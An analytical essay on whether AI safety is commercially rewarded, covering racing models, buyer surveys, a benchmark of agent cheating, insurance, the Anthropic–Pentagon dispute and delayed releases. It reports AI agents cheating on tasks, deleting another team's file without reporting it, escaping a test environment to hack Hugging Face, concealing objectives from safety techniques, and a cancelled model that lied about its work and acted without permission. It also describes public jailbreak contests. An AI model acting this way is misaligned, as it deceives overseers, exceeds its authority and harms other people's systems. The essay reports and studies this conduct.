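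Hobbhahn tries to address this in his definition, under which a product qualifies only if it speeds up safety more than capability and if improving it for customers also makes the most advanced systems safer. An outside firm's monitoring tools may well qualify, since building them does not involve training a more powerful model. It is less clear that a developer's work on getting models to follow instructions qualifies.

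### Competition between developers

Rinehart expects competition to improve alignment, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a less hopeful result. In its model, firms race to build AGI and divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also delays AGI's arrival and lowers the firm's chance of being first. The firms expect a very large reward for being first, and a catastrophe harms all of them no matter which one causes it.

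If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely when AGI arrives. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

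A much simpler contest with invented numbers shows why more rivals mean more speed. Each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is *x* divided by *S*, the sum of all firms' shares. The chance of catastrophe equals the winner's *x*, so a winner that put 40% into speed brings a 40% chance of catastrophe. Nobody gets the prize if a catastrophe happens, so each firm can expect a fraction *x*(1 − *x*)/*S* of it. When each of *N* firms makes its best choice given what the others do, they all choose *x* = (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1), which rises with *N*.

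In that contest, customers pay nothing for safety. Now suppose they do, and that each firm serves an equal part of the market and earns more from it the more it puts into safety. If all the firms put everything into safety, customers would pay them a total of *r* times the prize. The best choice becomes (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1 + *rN*), which gives these shares for speed, and so these chances of catastrophe:

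| Number of firms | Customers pay nothing for safety | Customers pay up to 10% of the prize | Customers pay up to 50% of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 38% | 31% |
| 5 | 44% | 42% | 35% |

Customers who pay for safety do slow the race, as Lightspeed would expect, but not by much unless they pay a lot compared with the prize for coming first. Even then, the risk falls only if they are paying for the kind of safety that prevents a catastrophe. If they are paying to keep their files intact, developers can satisfy them and race as before. Rinehart and Bueno de Mesquita et al. could therefore both be right. Competition may push developers to fix the faults that stop a model from selling, while leaving them less time for dangers that do not affect sales.

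Policy can change the outcome in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Giving each firm more resources makes the race both faster and safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of those resources on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many. A cautious public project can help in some circumstances, and so can a believable promise by one firm to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

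Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more doubtful about one firm acting alone. In the paper's model of three racing developers, when one slows down, its rivals only partly match it, so a single firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all three. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view, since Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as saying that it will not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does.

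Gan also estimates how much extra safety spending could reduce the risk if the race did not slow. In the starting scenario, each developer puts half its computing power into more capable models and 5% into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If every developer raised the safety share to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A common limit on the pace of research would cut it to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and other starting values give other results, so the comparison between the two measures matters more than the exact percentages. It suggests that even a loop that multiplied safety spending by five might leave most of the danger in place.

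These models leave out the link that Lightspeed and Anthropic emphasise. In Gan's model, what customers pay does not affect the developers' final reward, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that safety slows a firm down. The models therefore show what developers would do if the reward for being first mattered most to them, but not that safety is unprofitable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure in practice, noting that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

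In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits could help buyers see which agents are safe, but in Gan's model each developer would still gain as much as before from going faster.

### Which harms buyers will pay to prevent

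Whether safety pays depends heavily on which harm a developer wants to prevent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors cannot avoid such a risk by buying a different share, nor can customers by choosing a different agent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the rest of the public can learn little from the filing about the risks to them. That is partly because such filings are meant to inform investors, but neither buyers nor sellers have a similar duty to inform outsiders.

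The table starts with the harms a typical business buyer has the most reason to pay to prevent. The entries are judgements, and a new law or a better test could change several of them.

| What goes wrong | Who bears the harm | Can the buyer observe the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or corrupts the buyer's files | The buyer | Usually, in a trial or soon after |
| The agent leaks confidential data | The buyer and the people the data describe | Partly, since a leak can go unnoticed for months |
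| A stranger takes control of the agent through hidden instructions | The buyer first, then anyone the agent can reach | Partly, with expert testing |
| The agent gives the buyer's customers bad advice | Those customers, and the buyer if they complain or sue | Partly, through complaints and checks of its answers |
| The agent goes beyond its authority on another organisation's systems | The other organisation | Seldom, unless the buyer reads detailed logs |
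| Someone else uses the same model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The public | Hardly at all, since the buyer does not see other users' requests |
| The agent hides its misbehaviour from the people supervising it | The buyer at first, possibly many others later | Hardly at all, since the agent appears to work normally |
| People lose control of AI systems on a large scale | Everyone, including people who never used an agent | Not reliably before it happens |

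## What buyers of AI agents have done so far

Businesses began buying AI agents in large numbers in 2025, so we can now check parts of the chain that runs from safety spending to sales and back to safety spending. The evidence covers some links much better than others:

| Link | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety spending makes agents safer | Test scores differ widely between models, but there are no spending figures to compare them with |
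| Buyers can tell | Independent comparisons exist, but not data on how many buyers use them |
| Buyers reward safety | Surveys, companies' own statements and a few sales figures |
| The revenue reaches the developer | Large investments in other companies that sell controls for agents |
| The developer spends again on safety | Delayed releases and written policies, but no budgets |

### Do safety worries hold back use?

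Business leaders say they worry a good deal about agents. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, describes a survey by Harvard Business Review's research service, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* reports another. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers one for the software company SAS, and Cybersecurity Dive covers one by the accounting firm KPMG.

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
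|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Workato and Amazon Web Services | 6% fully trust agents to run core processes |
| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations | McKinsey | Nearly two-thirds name security and risk as the top barrier to scaling agents |
| SAS, published September 2026 | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | SAS | 66% trust agents |
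| KPMG | Business leaders | KPMG | 91% name data security, privacy and risk as the top influence on their AI plans |

Yet most of these organisations use agents or are trying them. In the SAS survey, nearly 90% of respondents said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions. Only 66% trusted agents, so at least a fifth of respondents must distrust agents but work in organisations that use them. In the Harvard survey, only 10% of organisations had considered agents and decided against them.

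Worry seems to affect which jobs companies give to agents more than whether they use them. In the Harvard survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. KPMG found that 43% of businesses did not let agents act alone in certain high-risk uses. Nearly 60% planned to have employees check everything an agent produced.

A safer agent could be worth more to buyers because their employees would spend less time checking its work. Suppose a task takes an employee 30 minutes at $60 an hour, and checking an agent's version takes 10 minutes. The agent saves $20 per task, not counting what the buyer pays for it. If it were safe enough for the employee to check only one task in ten, the saving would rise to an average of $29 per task, and the developer could charge up to $9 more. The survey results do not show whether buyers would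 pay that.

McKinsey's two-thirds figure probably overstates how much security holds agents back. Its respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so many of them deal with risk in their jobs, and McKinsey sells advice on the subject. Only about 8% of the organisations reported an AI incident. In Harvard's broader survey of business and technology leaders, 31% named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge.

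A much larger McKinsey survey, of more than 10,000 leaders, had more mixed results. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* reports that McKinsey found the real obstacle to be organisational problems, such as departments that work in isolation. But McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization* also lists legal and ethical risks and concerns about AI itself among the top barriers.

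Cost and poor explanations are also concerns. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. When SAS's respondents overrode an AI system, the most common reason was that it had not explained its answer well enough. They gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the answer was wrong.

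The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, published in August 2026, argues that unpredictable behaviour puts many firms off agents. But its sources have a commercial interest. Cyera, which told the magazine that a lack of trust had "stalled" adoption, sells protection against data leaks and unauthorised actions by agents. Cloud customers named security as their main challenge for a decade while they moved to the cloud, so the same complaint about agents is weak evidence that companies are avoiding them. Managers may not know how much their staff use agents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey for the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unapproved agent activity.

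### Telling a safer agent from a riskier one

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched an independent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, partly to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model. The tracker covers 17 tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

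*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test in which each model faces 25 scenarios and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary it should respect or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

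The table gives results for seven of the 20 models, and for three of them also the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | | |
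| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | | |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | | |

A buyer can use these results to tell some agents apart. Knowing the developer is not enough, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small gaps, such as the one between OpenAI's two models, probably mean little in a test with 25 scenarios. The percentages also don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a hospital or a bank, where its tasks may give it more or fewer chances.

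The three models with weapons results rank in the same order on all three tests. We would expect this if the methods that protect customers also protect everyone else, as Hobbhahn hopes, but three models, two of them from one developer, are far too few to show that they do.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 230 tries against the most resistant model and about six against the least. The most resistant model therefore protects much better against casual attackers, but a persistent one could still succeed.

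Testers may also define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses an AI monitor to find such cases and treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss some.

A model could also score low because it hides its cheating well. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its share filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, but that does not prevent concealment.

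The tracker is too new to have influenced many purchases. It also cannot show whether safety spending produced the better scores, because nobody outside the companies knows how much each developer spent.

### Certificates and insurance

Few buyers have time to study 17 tests, so a certificate could be a convenient substitute. In January 2025, Anthropic obtained one for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers how a company organises its AI work, so a company can hold the certificate even if no auditor has found that its agents behave well.

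Insurance could give buyers better information, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges an agent. If an insurer charges a hospital $20,000 a year to cover one agent and $60,000 to cover another, the hospital learns which agent the insurer considers safer and would save $40,000 a year on insurance by choosing it.

Two such products appeared in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, began offering insurance for agents together with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling insurance through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI tools that perform badly. There seem to be no public figures on how many agents or buyers these products cover.

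Other insurers have been more cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Cover for the largest harms may not be available at any price. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" after a catastrophic incident. An insurer's price could therefore help a buyer compare the risks of lost files or bad advice, but it would be little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe.

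### Do safer suppliers sell more?

Anthropic presents itself as the developer most committed to safety, and businesses have bought a great deal from it. PitchBook (2026) reported in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them each paid over $1 million a year. It also estimated that existing customers as a group were spending about 40% more each year. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%.

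Safety may have helped, because it has reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors', according to *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026). But these figures would look the same if customers had preferred Claude for writing code, which Kahn considered a large part of its appeal.

The third quarter of 2026 provides a rough test of the two explanations. In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If safety determined sales, customers should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI and others. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards.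 He attributes this mainly to the quality of its models, since users disliked several new versions of Claude but were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The most publicised safety failure of the year did not produce a visible rush of buyers to Anthropic, the competitor best known for safety. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because many businesses cannot change suppliers within weeks. Anthropic's own models had also gone out of control in tests that summer, according to The Economist, and Mowshowitz mentions seasonal effects and problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model.

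The cheating results make it even harder to isolate the effect of safety on purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, also had the seven best results in Gray Swan's test. A company that chose an agent only for its ability would therefore often get one that seldom cheats, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the company chose it for safety.

Researchers could use the launch of the tracker to look for a separate effect of the scores on buyers. Some models presumably scored much worse than their customers expected. If use of those models fell after 1 December compared with use of equally capable models at similar prices, the scores probably influenced buyers. The comparison would have to leave out models whose developers released new versions at about the same time.

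McKinsey found that organisations that invested $25 million or more in responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had affected their operating profit by more than 5%. It concludes that such investment is "not a tax on innovation". But only very large organisations can spend that much on responsible AI, and those that do have probably also spent heavily on AI itself, so they might have reported large gains anyway.

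Advertising safety could reduce total demand for AI while helping the company that does it. Gioino compares Anthropic with the airlines, which by the 1930s avoided any hint of danger in their advertisements and dropped the word "safe" after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. She argues that Anthropic's talk of risk may reassure engineers and corporate buyers, but it reminds everyone else that AI could be dangerous. Amodei disagrees and blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised. Neither has evidence that isolates the effect of what AI companies say.

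### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic risked losing government business by keeping a safety limit on its models. It had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the department use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Nolan reports, President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the government in effect used a security rule to punish it for keeping the safety limit.

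Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later. In the following days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Axios suggested that putting competition before safety might not win over consumers.

The downloads are weak evidence that safety increases revenue. The dispute gave Anthropic a great deal of publicity, and some people may have downloaded the app to make a political point. A download by itself brings in no money, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which do not usually choose an agent based on app download rankings.

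Anthropic's wider business grew quickly after the dispute began. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put its annualized revenue at $14 billion and its valuation at $380 billion in mid-February. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that its valuation had come close to $1 trillion and passed OpenAI's. By the third quarter, its annualized revenue was about $67 billion. Its refusal to go along with the Pentagon evidently did not ruin the company, but demand for AI was growing so fast that we cannot tell whether the refusal helped or hurt sales.

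The dispute continued into the autumn. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Pentagon also confirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model that month, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

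According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company says its stance on safety could bring heavier regulation. Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that any customer has left.

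Anthropic's limit would mainly have protected people the government might watch or attack. The buyer did not want that protection and could get models from another supplier. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement allows broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, Anthropic may have lost the business without preventing the uses it objected to.

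### Who earns the money that buyers spend on control

Companies worried about agents often buy controls from third parties rather than from the agent's developer. The Economist reported that the share prices of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the two largest cybersecurity firms, had roughly doubled between January and August 2026. Cyera's valuation had quadrupled in 18 months to $12 billion. Investors had put $100 million into Scaled Cognition, which promises models that make fewer plausible but wrong statements. Other start-ups sell tests for agents, digital identities that help establish who is liable, and switches that stop an agent in an emergency.

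These are mostly investors' bets on future sales, which are weaker evidence than customers' past spending. Some of the demand also comes from attackers' growing use of AI, and would exist even if no company used agents. Still, investors evidently expect businesses to spend a lot on controlling agents, which supports Hobbhahn's narrower claim that some safety products can be profitable.

Buyers' behavior so far gives less support to the claim that a developer's own safety work pays for itself. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $1 million a year for agents and another firm $200,000 to monitor them. A developer whose agents needed no monitoring could charge up to $200,000 more, but only after convincing the hospital that it could safely switch the monitoring off. Until then, the monitoring firm keeps the money. That firm can improve its monitors, but it does not decide how the developer trains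 its next model.

### Delayed releases

OpenAI delayed its work for safety several times in 2026, and probably lost some sales as a result. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, it paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The release began in early September with a limited group of organisations.

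Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before its planned launch. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than the previous version about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

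Cancelling a product is much better evidence of commitment than making a promise, because the developer gives something up. But a company that cared only about profit might also have held back an agent that lied about its work and exceeded its instructions, since customers would soon have noticed. Customer demand is less likely to explain the August delay, because the main danger was to other people's computers. However, OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, and may have feared regulators and lawsuits as much as harm to the public.

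The cancellation also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models a week before the news. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's customers therefore waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a better model, and got one that seems to behave well.

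OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Such delays are a safety cost that would not appear in any safety budget. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay cost it 5% of its sales over those six weeks (an invented figure), it would lose almost $400 million.

### Loosened promises

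Developers have also given themselves more freedom to put competition first, which can make their safety rules depend on what the least careful competitor does. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", Fortune (2025) reported.

Anthropic weakened its main commitment in February 2026, the month of its dispute with the Pentagon. Its original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the new version replaced this requirement with goals that the company grades itself. Axios describes a narrower change, in which Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous models, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The quotation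 supports Axios's reading, but the difference is small for a company with close rivals, because the promise lapses once they catch up.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also adds published risk reports, which the company aims to have independent experts review. The reports could help buyers and the public judge its models, and they cost Anthropic much less than a pause would.

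That same month, Amodei said in an interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." Anthropic's revenue had by then grown tenfold in each of the previous three years. If safety work had been bringing in enough business to pay for itself, we might expect the company's chief executive to say that it eased that pressure, although parts of it may still have been profitable.

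In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards and to argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The promise requires little of OpenAI until such an agreement exists.

Outside investors may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could consider Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI releases a stronger product first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) adds that some investors could value Anthropic's shares less because of its legal duty to a public purpose. But outside investors would have little power to change the company's course. According to Anthropic's filing, trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the board, and the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on matters that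 go to stockholders generally. Anthropic's leaders can therefore spend more on safety than investors would like, but they can also spend less than the public would like.

### Safety budgets

None of the leading developers seems to publish how much it has spent on safety over several years, which we would need to know to tell whether developers reinvest revenue in safety. SAN reports that Anthropic has spent almost all its revenue on research and development, and that its leaders expect the share to fall to 65%, but these figures combine safety research with work on more capable models. If safety received a constant tenth of the research and development budget, it would fall from almost 10% of revenue to 6.5%, although the dollar amount could still rise as the company grew.

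A published safety budget would also be hard to interpret, because a company could count work on following instructions as either safety or capability. Staff numbers are becoming less informative too, because Nolan reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The computing power used for each kind of research would probably be a better measure.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.
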